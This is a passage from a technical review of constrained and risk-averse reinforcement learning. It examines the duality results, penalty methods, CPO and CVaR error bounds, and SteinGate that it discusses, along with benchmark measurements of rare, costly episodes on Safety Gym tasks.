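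In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain and colleagues (2019) proved strong duality for a general class of policies. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, it holds approximately if the class is rich enough. The result is useful because searching for λ is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint, whereas searching for a policy is not convex. The problem is still hard because each λ tried requires finding the best policy for that λ, and Paternain and colleagues say that a solution may be out of reach.

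In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues constructed a problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads the agent to the desired policy. Neither fixed weights nor ordinary Lagrangian training can solve such a problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the Lagrange multiplier λ to the state and keep updating it while the policy runs.

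For the delivery robot, for example, each crash raises λ and each run without a crash lowers it slightly. The robot takes the risky route when λ is below 200 and the safe route when it is above. Since λ then stays near 200, its increases and decreases must balance, which requires a long-run crash rate of 0.005. The oscillation that causes trouble in ordinary Lagrangian training produces the right mixture of routes here. However, the limit applies only to the average over many runs, and the robot must keep counting its crashes after training.

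Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) extended duality to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. These measures, called optimised certainty equivalents, have the same form as the CVaR formula in the previous section but allow other functions of the loss beyond the allowance b. Fixing b again leaves an ordinary average, so strong duality holds if some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). When b must also be chosen, the proof needs Slater's condition to hold for a range of allowances around the best one. Designers do not know this range in practice, and it is an open question whether strong duality holds without the extra condition.

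The theorem does not apply to the CVaR of episode cost, because Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to single steps pooled over time. The two running robots in the previous section showed that this cannot replace a limit on whole episodes. Their convergence proof shows only that training comes close to a point where small changes bring little improvement, and how close depends on the error of the learner that supplies the policies. In their four navigation tasks, the trained agents had an average cost of zero over the last ten episodes, while an unconstrained learner had costs between 38 and 207. In the task with buttons, the reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6.

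### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The mixing problem arises because the constraint limits an average over many episodes. If the budget instead applies to each episode, an agent that knows how much is left can act accordingly. *Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state, much as the CVaR methods of the previous section add the remaining allowance. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), the agent in this method receives the task reward while the remaining budget is at least zero, and minus infinity once it is negative.

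If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, any policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an average return of minus infinity. If some policy never exceeds the budget, an optimal policy never does either, so P(C > d) = 0, and the designer doesn't need to know any crash probabilities. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, even one in a billion, they all have an average return of minus infinity and the objective can't rank them.

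A neural network can't learn from infinite rewards, so an implementation needs a finite penalty, whose size the designer must still choose. Sootla and colleagues added the budget to the state of several standard learning algorithms and reported policies that are safe "almost surely", or with probability one. They base this claim on test results, but no finite number of test episodes can establish a probability of one. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one because its regret proof needs bounded values.

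*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) also uses a finite penalty. Its method adds the cost so far to the state and penalises only episodes that exceed the budget, subtracting λ times the episode's entire cost from its reward. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, penalises all cost, including cost that the budget allows.

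Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes and a limit of 4 on the average cost. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, so it is the only one within the limit. A Lagrangian multiplier has to exceed 2.5 to make the third route optimal, whereas λ in the new method only has to exceed 1. The example also requires the agent to take each route at least 10% of the time. Under both methods, the agent then takes the third route 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 4. Neither method finds the best mixture, since taking the third route half the time would earn 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4.

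Their main theorem accordingly shows that a large enough λ keeps the mean cost within the budget, but not that the return is the best possible. Let G now be the gap between the best return without a constraint and the best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget. Under an optimal policy, episodes over the budget can add at most G/λ to the mean cost. Let φ be the budget minus the most that episodes within the budget can add to the mean cost. If λ is at least G/φ, episodes over the budget add at most φ, so the mean cost cannot exceed the budget d.

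In the three-route example without forced choices, G is 5 and φ is 1, so λ = 5 is enough. However, if a running robot can use its full budget of 25 in every episode by breaking the speed limit on exactly 25 steps, then φ is zero and no finite λ satisfies the condition.

A variant of the method penalises only the excess, λ × max(C − d, 0). Jiang and colleagues present it as a CVaR constraint, but what it limits is the average excess over the budget. The two are related all the same. For an optimal policy, the average excess is at most G/λ, again because a policy that never exceeds the budget is available. Setting b = d in the CVaR formula then gives

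CVaR_q(C) ≤ d + G/(λq)

With G = 100, q = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, the CVaR of an optimal policy is at most one unit above the budget. For the penalty to guarantee this limit, the designer needs an upper bound on G, a task in which some policy never exceeds the budget, and an optimal policy for the penalised objective.

Jiang and colleagues do not use their theorem to set λ in the algorithms they tested. One algorithm lowers λ by 5% whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget, until λ reaches a preset minimum. Another also uses a cost critic to exclude actions it predicts will exceed the budget, although the paper presents not relying on cost estimates as an advantage of the approach. This algorithm earned the highest reward within a cost limit of 15 on two navigation tasks, averaged over five training runs, but the result can't separate the penalty's effect on safety from the critic's.

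### What fails with neural networks

All these results depend on a cost signal that records the harm the designer cares about. If the robot's sensors miss half of the crashes on the risky route, the threshold rises from 200 to 400, and if they miss all of them, no penalty is large enough. Neither this problem nor the need for a policy that satisfies the constraint is specific to neural networks. Whether such a policy is available depends mainly on the task, although a small network may be unable to represent one that exists. ROSARL doesn't need such a policy because it aims only for the lowest achievable risk.

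The premise of exact optimality fails with neural networks, and Massiani and colleagues state that their analysis does not hold for such networks. In their theorem, a larger penalty lowers the value of doomed states and leaves all other values unchanged. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update that lowers its estimate for a doomed state can also change its estimates for safe ones.

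If a trained policy falls short of the optimal penalised value by ε, its extra crash probability is at most (G + ε)/P instead of G/P. Raising P brings this bound towards zero only if ε grows more slowly than P, and it may not, because larger penalties also mean larger errors in the value estimates. If ε is always 1% of P, for example, the bound never falls below 1%. None of these papers measures ε for its neural-network policies, so the bound cannot be calculated for those policies.

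Large penalties also make training harder. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and in some benchmark experiments stronger penalties made the return collapse. Rare crashes are also hard to sample. If the risky route crashes with probability 0.0001, 99% of 100-run batches on it contain no crash, and the agent learns the same thing from those batches whatever the penalty. When a crash occurs, a penalty of 20,000 lowers the batch average by 200, although the two routes differ by only 2 in reward. The agent would have to average about 10,000 runs to bring the random error in the average penalty down to 2.

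## What do the error bounds published with these methods prove?

The penalty theorems in the previous section assume an exactly optimal policy. Other papers prove bounds that start from the learner's current policy. These bounds limit how much cost or risk can rise when an update changes that policy, or how far a critic's estimate of tail risk can be from the true value. Four sources of error separate the setting of such a theorem from a trained network, and most of the bounds cover only one or two.

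Sampling error arises because the learner has a limited number of episodes. If a policy exceeds its budget in 5% of episodes, a batch of 16 episodes contains no violation 44% of the time.

The critic's prediction error is the difference between the future cost it predicts and the true future cost. More episodes don't necessarily eliminate this error, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions.

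Incomplete optimisation means training doesn't find the policy the theorem describes. For example, the program may solve a simplified version of the update problem or stop before the multiplier converges.

The remaining error arises because the policy visits different states after an update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate a new policy's cost from episodes of the old policy alone. Methods therefore use a surrogate, an estimate that combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states.

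Suppose a robot enters a side corridor in 1% of episodes and drives fast in 1% of those, at a cost of 100. Its mean cost per episode is 0.01. An update that doubles both probabilities raises the mean cost to 0.04, and the surrogate gives 0.03. An update that raises both to 50% raises the mean cost to 25, but the surrogate gives only 0.99, because it adds the separate effects of the two changes and leaves out their combined effect.

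### The bound for Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known bound on this last error belongs to CPO, one of the standard baselines. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy to maximise the surrogate reward under two conditions. Its surrogate cost must not exceed the budget, and the policy must lie in a trust region around the old one, which limits how much the action probabilities may change on average. They prove that the new policy then satisfies

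J(new) ≤ d + √(2Δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²

- J(new) is the average discounted cost of the policy after the update.
- d is the budget, which here applies to discounted cost.
- Δ is the size of the trust region, measured as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- γ is the discount factor.
- A is the worst-case advantage. The advantage of an action is the extra future cost of taking it once and then returning to the old policy. For each state, one averages the advantage over the new policy's actions, and A is the largest of these averages in absolute value.

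The proof starts from the trust region's limit of √(Δ/2) on the average change in action probabilities. A change within this limit can shift the distribution of visited states by an amount that grows with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. The surrogate can then be wrong in each state by an amount that depends on A.

With Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the bound allows discounted cost to exceed the budget by up to 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out.

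To keep the excess at 10, the trust region would have to shrink by a factor of roughly 20,000, to about 0.0000005. Each update could then move the network's parameters only about 1/140 as far. Even an excess of 10 is large, because a budget of 25 violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to only 2.5 after discounting.

Setting A to 1 does not exaggerate the problem, since single advantages can approach 100 when the cost per step is as high as 1. A shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, so the true excess falls faster than the square root of Δ. But the robot cannot measure A from its batch, because A is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

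The bound accounts only for the change in which states the policy visits. It assumes that the current policy's cost and the advantages are known exactly and that the program solves the update problem exactly. In the implementation, Achiam and colleagues estimated these quantities from samples and solved a simpler approximation of the update problem. When no policy in the trust region met the approximate constraint, they took a step aimed only at reducing cost, which the theorem doesn't cover.

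Achiam and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They derived an update guaranteed to stay within the budget but did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice. To compensate for the approximations, they added a cost for states from which a learned model predicted danger. CPO then kept cost close to the limit in their simulated running and gathering tasks.

### Assuming a shape for the tail

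CPO's bound applies to the mean cost. Methods that target the tail have the further difficulty that each batch contains few high-cost episodes, so some assume a shape for the cost distribution and calculate the tail from that shape.

WCSAC, a method from 2021, treats the distribution of future cost as Gaussian, so it can calculate CVaR from the mean and standard deviation alone. At q = 0.1, the Gaussian CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For the policy with 90 cost-free episodes and 10 episodes that cost 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true value is 100.

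The error grows as disasters become rarer. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is again 10, but at q = 0.01 the Gaussian formula gives 275 instead of 1,000. The formula can also overestimate the tail cost. If costs are 0 or 20 with equal probability, it gives 27.6 at q = 0.1, although no episode costs more than 20.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise WCSAC for this assumption and replace the bell curve with a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. For independent draws from one distribution, the amounts by which costs exceed a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

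P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, a positive shape gives a heavier one, and a negative shape gives a tail that ends at a maximum value. EVO fits this curve to the costs above a threshold and uses it to estimate a high quantile of the excess. The constraint requires the threshold plus this quantile to stay within the budget. If the fitted curve is right, the constraint limits VaR, not CVaR.

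The curve is more flexible than a Gaussian, and it fitted the tail better in Gao and colleagues' own data. But the theorem describes a limit as the threshold rises, while EVO sets its threshold at the mean cost, which is usually not far into the tail. Training also changes the policy, so episodes from different updates don't come from the same distribution.

Small samples add to the problem. Suppose that 20 out of 40 episodes exceed the mean cost of 10, by 5 on average. The cost exceeded in one episode out of 200 is then 33 if the shape parameter ξ is 0, and 55 if ξ is 0.5. With 20 excesses, the standard error of an estimate of ξ is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the data can hardly distinguish the two cases. A fitted curve also can't reveal a different kind of accident. If a robot often scrapes walls and falls down the stairs once in 1,000 episodes, the cost of a fall can't be estimated from the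 scrapes.

EVO reuses episodes from earlier policies to get more data. The paper's formula multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. Multiplying costs this way can correct an average but not a tail. An episode that cost 10 and is now twice as likely should count twice, but the formula treats it as one episode that cost 20.

The abstract also promises "strict constraint satisfaction at a zero-violation quantile level". In the update, EVO adds the fitted quantile to the surrogate cost, so the quantile acts as a safety margin within the budget. This margin guarantees that mean cost stays within the budget if it is at least as large as the possible error from the change in states. Under CPO's bound, with the numbers above, the margin would have to be about 1,400, which is too large for any budget on a scale that ends at 100.

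### Theorems that start from a CVaR limit

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, avoid assuming a shape during training. Their cost critic learns the quantiles of discounted future cost, and the average of the upper quantiles gives its estimate of CVaR. (The later version of WCSAC also learns quantiles.) Let e be the root mean squared error of the predicted quantiles for some state and action. Their first theorem states that

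|true CVaR − predicted CVaR| ≤ e/√q

If the predicted CVaR is within the budget, the true CVaR can exceed the budget by at most e/√q. The worst case occurs when the whole error lies in the tail. For e = 1, the bound is 10 at q = 0.01 and about 1.4 at q = 0.5, the value used in their experiments.

This bound covers the critic's prediction error only if e is known, and calculating e requires the true distribution, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. In theory, they could have guaranteed the limit by lowering the budget by e/√q, but they kept the original budget and argued that e was small because the critic's training loss soon became small. That loss compares one prediction with another, so a critic can have a low loss and still be wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover the error from averaging a limited number of predicted quantiles, and it applies to the discounted cost from one state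 and action, not the cost of an episode.

Another theorem in the paper bounds the probability of a violation. In the notation used here, it reads

P(C > d) ≤ q × (1 − ξ)^(1/ξ)

with q/e for ξ = 0, where e is now the number 2.718. (The paper uses one symbol for the tail share in its definition of CVaR and for one minus the tail share in this proof, but the two are equal at 0.5.) At q = 0.5 and ξ = 0, at most 18% of outcomes exceed the budget.

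This theorem assumes that costs above VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, that its shape parameter lies between 0 and 1, and that the true CVaR is already at or below d. The last assumption is what training is supposed to achieve. The theorem therefore converts a CVaR limit into a probability, as does the simpler result that fewer than a share q of episodes exceed the budget. The assumption about shape only tightens that result from 50% to 18%.

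If the tail has another shape, the tighter figure can be wrong. Suppose that 49% of episodes have a cost of 25.5 and the rest have a cost of zero. The worst half then averages 24.99, so the policy meets a CVaR limit of 25 at q = 0.5, even though 49% of its episodes have costs above 25.

Methods can also exceed the CVaR limit in practice. Keswani and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator with a cost budget of 0.1 per episode. The average cost of every method stayed above that budget, so the CVaR, which is never lower than the average, did too.

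Their last result is about updating the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes instead of the mean. They prove that this never gives a smaller step than the mean would, and that the step is strictly larger, before the multiplier is floored at zero, unless all recent costs are equal. This holds for any sample, but the step can still be negative. For example, the 90/10 policy has a CVaR of 20 at q = 0.5, so with a budget of 25 the multiplier still falls.

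The main experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each and 30 test episodes. The method had the lowest average cost in seven tasks, including one tie. This is evidence that the method as a whole reduces average cost. The results don't test the theorems about the tail, because the main comparison includes neither CVaR nor the share of episodes over budget.

### How SteinGate decides when to pursue reward

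*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) specifies an acceptable cost distribution and checks whether the costs of recent episodes are close to it, without fitting a tail. Training optimizes for reward as long as they are close, and otherwise only for lower cost.

SteinGate first converts each episode's cost C into the share of the budget d that it used, capped at 1, so x = min(C/d, 1). With a budget of 25, an episode that costs 26 and one that costs 1,000 both become 1. Every later step treats the two the same, so nothing in the method limits how far an episode can exceed the budget.

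The designer defines the safe reference distribution by choosing an acceptable share of cost-free episodes, an acceptable share of violations, and a smooth curve for everything in between. The default curve is a Beta(2, 5) distribution, under which an episode uses 2/7 of the budget on average. The reference is a specification that may be impossible for any policy to match.

The discrepancy measures how far the recent episodes are from this reference. One part of it counts any shortfall in cost-free episodes and any excess violations. For example, if the reference allows 2% violations and the batch has 10%, this adds 0.08. Having fewer violations than the reference allows adds nothing.

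The other part compares the costs in between with the smooth curve, using a technique by the statistician Charles Stein. The curve's formula gives expressions that average exactly zero if costs follow the curve. For Beta(2, 5), one such expression is 2 − 7x. If episodes use half the budget on average, it averages −1.5, which shows that the costs don't follow the curve. The kernelised Stein discrepancy is the largest departure from zero over a family of such expressions. It can be computed from the curve's formula and samples from the policy, without estimating the policy's own cost distribution.

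SteinGate combines these parts in a number that the paper calls a certificate:

U = reference risk + λ × discrepancy

Risk is the average of a smooth function of x that rises from 0 to 1, so it approximates the probability of a high cost. Unlike the multiplier in earlier sections, the weight λ never mixes reward and cost in one objective. If U is at most 0.10, the next update optimizes for reward; otherwise, it optimizes only for lower cost.

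Chemingui and colleagues prove that the true risk of the current policy is at most U if λ is at least 1 and no smaller than a constant that depends on the reference. They also bound the sampling error of U. However, the experiments weight the first part of the discrepancy by 1 and the Stein part by only 0.1. The estimator also squares the Stein discrepancy, which shrinks small mismatches further. The quantity used to control training therefore differs from the one in the proof.

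The implementation also has a step the paper calls "Heuristic Override". This step replaces U with a batch's average risk if the batch contains practically no violations and that average is no higher than the reference risk.

The override may be the only way to allow a reward update. The settings include a value of 0.5 that the paper doesn't explain. If it is the point where the risk function crosses one half, the reference risk is about 0.11, because a Beta(2, 5) variable exceeds 0.5 with probability 7/64. U would then always be above 0.10, which is too high for a reward update without the override. With 16 episodes, the rule would amount to requiring no violations and at most one episode that uses more than half the budget.

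### The condition in SteinGate's theorem

The main safety result, Theorem 4.3, concerns the policy after an update. It states that the new policy's risk stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the update satisfies a tightened constraint and

λ ≥ 2H × A × D / S

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- A is again the worst-case advantage, now for risk instead of cost.
- D is the average change in action probabilities at each step, summed over the episode.
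- S is a lower estimate of the discrepancy between the current policy's costs and the reference.

The tightened constraint requires the surrogate risk plus a margin of λ × S to be at most 0.10. The surrogate can be wrong by up to 2H × A × D because of the change in states. The condition on λ therefore only requires the margin to be at least as large as this error, which is CPO's argument with a safety margin added.

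The proof uses λ and S only through their product, so any other margin of the same size would work. The discrepancy also moves the margin in the wrong direction, shrinking it as the policy gets closer to the safe reference. If the policy matches the reference exactly, the discrepancy and the margin are both zero, and no finite λ satisfies the condition unless the error term is also zero.

The theorem covers the change in states, but its stated probability applies only to the estimate of the discrepancy. The proof treats the current risk and the advantages as exact and assumes that the program finds a policy that meets the tightened constraint. The theorem therefore does not cover sampling error in the risk or the advantages, the critic's error or incomplete optimisation.

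The experiments do not verify the condition. Both weights are fixed in advance, and the paper reports no calculation of the right-hand side. That calculation is awkward because A and D depend on the next policy, but choosing that policy requires knowing λ first. Worst-case values could be used instead, but they would make the required λ even larger.

The margin also has to be far larger than the risk limit allows. With 1,000 steps, a trust region of 0.01 allows an average change in action probabilities of up to 0.07 per step, so D can reach about 71. Even if A is only 0.01, the margin must then be at least 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 71, or about 1,400, while a risk limit of 0.10 has room for a margin of roughly 0.10 at most. Neither of the two procedures printed in the paper includes the tightened constraint.

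Batch size alone would make the condition impossible to meet. The Goal tasks use 16 episodes per update by default, and one experiment varied the number between 8 and 32. The formula for S subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and this allowance depends on the largest value of the function behind the Stein discrepancy. Even if that largest value were only 1, S would be zero at δ = 0.05 for every batch of 16 with at least one cost strictly between zero and the budget. The condition would then divide by zero, so no finite λ could meet it. With the default reference and a standard Gaussian kernel, the largest value is above 100 billion, because the Stein expressions become extremely large near both ends of the scale.

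Even if all these obstacles disappeared and the theorem applied, a risk limit of 0.10 would allow about one episode in ten to exceed the budget, with no limit on the size of the excess.

### What the SteinGate experiments show

The experimental results are much better than the theory might suggest. Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps in six runs per task, with a budget of 25. PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are navigation tasks for a simple robot and a car. The table gives the share of episodes that stayed within budget during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes.

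| Task | Method | Episodes within budget | Return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 |
| PointGoal1 | EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 |
| PointGoal1 | SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | CPO | 25.7% | 22.86 |
| CarGoal1 | EVO | 99.7% | 3.23 |
| CarGoal1 | SteinGate | 99.8% | 12.65 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO by this measure and achieved 2.5 to 4 times its return. CPO, which has the formal bound from 2017, exceeded the budget in about three quarters of its episodes. SteinGate uses CPO for its updates, so deciding when to pursue reward evidently matters a great deal.

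The comparison may understate the return EVO can achieve with better settings. EVO's published code leaves nine settings undocumented, so Chemingui and colleagues chose them using the EVO paper's description and a limited number of trials.

In the paper, "tail feasibility" is the share of episodes at the end of training that stay within budget. "Tail" does not refer to the high-cost end of the cost distribution. On PointGoal1, about 26 of the last 2,000 episodes in each run (1.3%) were over budget. The table doesn't show how far over they were, so an episode's cost could have been 26 or 600.

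The results don't show how much the Stein discrepancy contributes either. On PointGoal1, replacing the default reference with a stricter or differently shaped one had little effect on costs, although the stricter one lowered the return. The paper doesn't compare SteinGate with a simpler switch that only counts violations in each batch. Such a switch might do almost as well, particularly if the override determines most of the decisions.

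### What a vacuous bound is still good for

A bound can help in designing the training even if it proves nothing about the trained policy. CPO's analysis shows why updates should be small. The surrogate has the same value and slope as the true cost at the current policy, so it predicts the effect of a small step in any direction. In the corridor example, the error is 0.01 when the two probabilities double and 24 when they rise to 50%. This gives designers a reason to limit the change per update, even if the limit that works in practice is thousands of times looser than the one the theorem requires.

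The bounds also loosen as tasks get longer and tails get smaller. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in CPO's bound by 100, which is a reason to distrust surrogates in long tasks. Keswani and colleagues' bound allows ten times the error in CVaR when the tail share q is 100 times smaller, so a critic that is good enough at q = 0.5 may be useless at q = 0.005.

Such trends are only suggestive, since an upper bound can rise while the true error stays the same. For the same reason, the method with the tighter bound isn't necessarily the better one. Keswani and colleagues show that a limit on predicted CVaR gives a tighter bound on true CVaR than a limit on predicted mean cost does. With a budget of 25, q = 0.5 and a quantile error of 1, the bound is 26.4 under the CVaR limit and 52 under the mean limit. But a policy trained under the mean limit may have a true CVaR far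 below 52, or even below that of a policy trained under the CVaR limit.

Developers can often measure the errors that these theorems only bound. After an update, they can compare the surrogate's prediction with the average cost of fresh episodes, which shows the combined effect of all four errors for that policy. They have to repeat the measurement after the next update, because training can change which states the policy visits. Once the policy is frozen, training no longer changes those states, so a confidence interval for its violation rate only has to account for sampling error.

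## What have benchmark comparisons found about rare, costly episodes?

Most published measurements of costly episodes come from one family of simulated tasks. OpenAI released it as Safety Gym in 2019, and Jiaming Ji and colleagues extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In its navigation tasks, a small robot or a car drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box, and incurs cost when it enters a hazard zone or hits an obstacle. In its velocity tasks, a simulated robot must run or swim without exceeding a speed limit. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the level of difficulty, and higher levels have more hazards. Episodes normally last 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25.

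Researchers usually report each method's average return and average cost, as *Safety-Gymnasium* does in its result tables. In the velocity tasks, these averages can be enough to show that even the worst tenth of episodes had a low average cost. In one set of eight such tasks, where several learners jointly controlled a single robot, a Lagrangian method had a mean cost of at most 0.61 in six tasks. The worst tenth of episodes in those six therefore can't have averaged more than about 6, ten times the mean. With a mean cost of 20, the worst tenth could average as much as 200.

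*Saute RL* was an early exception and reported the 90% and 99% quantiles of cost for the Car Goal task. A Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint had a mean cost of 1 and a 90% quantile of zero, but a 99% quantile of 39. The paper's own method had a mean of 0.22 and zero at both quantiles. At most one episode in a hundred therefore had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least 22.

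### Standard methods in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard methods in three navigation tasks. The methods were CPO; FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same update problem as CPO with simpler calculations; and the Lagrangian versions of three general learning algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC. After a million training steps, they froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. In these tests, the policy always took its average action, without the random variation it uses in training. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at q = 0.1 is at most 25.

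| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
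| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of the nine results was tail-safe, and the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Each row averages between one and four training runs.

Eight of the nine rows in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* are over budget on average as well as in the tail, so reporting mean cost would have revealed the problem. Only CPO on PointGoal1 matches the title, staying within budget on average but not in the tail. Its worst 10 of 100 episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost, compared with about a quarter for the three methods with high returns.

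Later tests in the same paper produced two more cases of this kind, both in the box-pushing task PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's own method OQ-SAC had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

All three of these results came with returns between −0.1 and 2.9, so the robots made little or no progress on their tasks. In these experiments, then, a policy had a mean cost within budget but a bad tail only when the robot made so little progress. Tetteh and Fleming also recorded when OQ-SAC's policies incurred costs. In the worst navigation episodes, the violations continued over long stretches. A robot stuck in a hazard would produce this pattern, because it incurs cost at every step until it gets out or the episode ends.

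### Stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. Every run had a different configuration.

- In 13 runs, a critic predicted the worst violation still to come. Most of these used its prediction as a penalty, and some let the policy pursue reward only in states from which the critic judged safety achievable.
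- In four runs, the remaining budget was part of the state, as in *Saute RL*.
- In 12 runs, the Lagrangian multiplier responded to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
- In nine runs, a critic predicted the quantiles of future cost for each action, and the policy's penalty was the average of the upper ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint became stricter, return fell towards zero, while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. The methods with a multiplier kept a high return only when λ was close to zero, and their mean costs were then far over budget.

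The third kind of constraint calculated CVaR at q = 0.1 from the ten most recent episodes, so each estimate was just the cost of the worst of those ten. The multiplier therefore followed a noisy signal, and its failure is weak evidence against multipliers that use more data.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty on cost also discourages it from doing the task. This could explain the loss of return but not why rare, costly episodes persist. The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that stood still would incur cost only if it started inside one. Policies with almost no return and a CVaR above 130 appear to do worse than standing still, which suggests a failure of training as well as a conflict between reward and safety.

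### Speed limits

The velocity tasks gave quite different results. Tetteh and Fleming tested four of them with OQ-SAC, which they adapted from the ORAC method in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). OQ-SAC penalises each action by the average of the upper quarter of its predicted cost quantiles. To avoid excessive caution while collecting data, it also shifts towards actions that might have high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates where its critics disagree.

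OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. The table covers the two tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tails and includes two variants of OQ-SAC. One variant replaces the tail penalty with a penalty on mean cost, and the other leaves out the shift in actions.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
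|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC with mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC without the shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

The tail penalty was evidently unnecessary here, since the variant that penalised only mean cost was equally safe and had a higher return on Hopper. The returns on HalfCheetah are not comparable because the full method trained for only half as long as the variants. Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both components at once. All versions also kept several cost critics, trained more often on costly steps and used a fixed multiplier chosen for each task. Any of these could explain the advantage over SAC-Lagrangian.

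Lowering the training budget also made some methods without a tail penalty tail-safe. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah, though its return was only 1,693. With a budget of 5, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were tail-safe on Hopper, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. Each of these results comes from one training run. WCSAC, which has a tail penalty, was tail-safe in every run on two tasks but had an average CVaR of 180 on Hopper.

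A mean-cost penalty can be enough to control the tail if it keeps the mean low enough. OQ-SAC's tail was safe because the policy incurred hardly any cost. Its mean costs on the four tasks ranged from 0 to 2.4, below the mean of q × d = 2.5 that guarantees a CVaR within the budget. A policy doesn't need a penalty on the shape of the cost distribution if it can stay just below the speed limit and still earn a good return.

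### Why the two kinds of task differ

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both within budget and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of test episodes on Walker2d, another running task, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, some of the episodes within budget had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were within budget.

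This explanation nearly restates the result. If CVaR at q = 0.1 is at most 25, more than 90% of episodes must be within budget. If the average return is also high, most of those episodes will usually have a high return. The pattern describes success but doesn't explain why success is rare in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming claim only an association, and they point out that task type and cost pattern always changed together, since every success was a velocity task and every failure was a navigation task.

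They tried to separate the two by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

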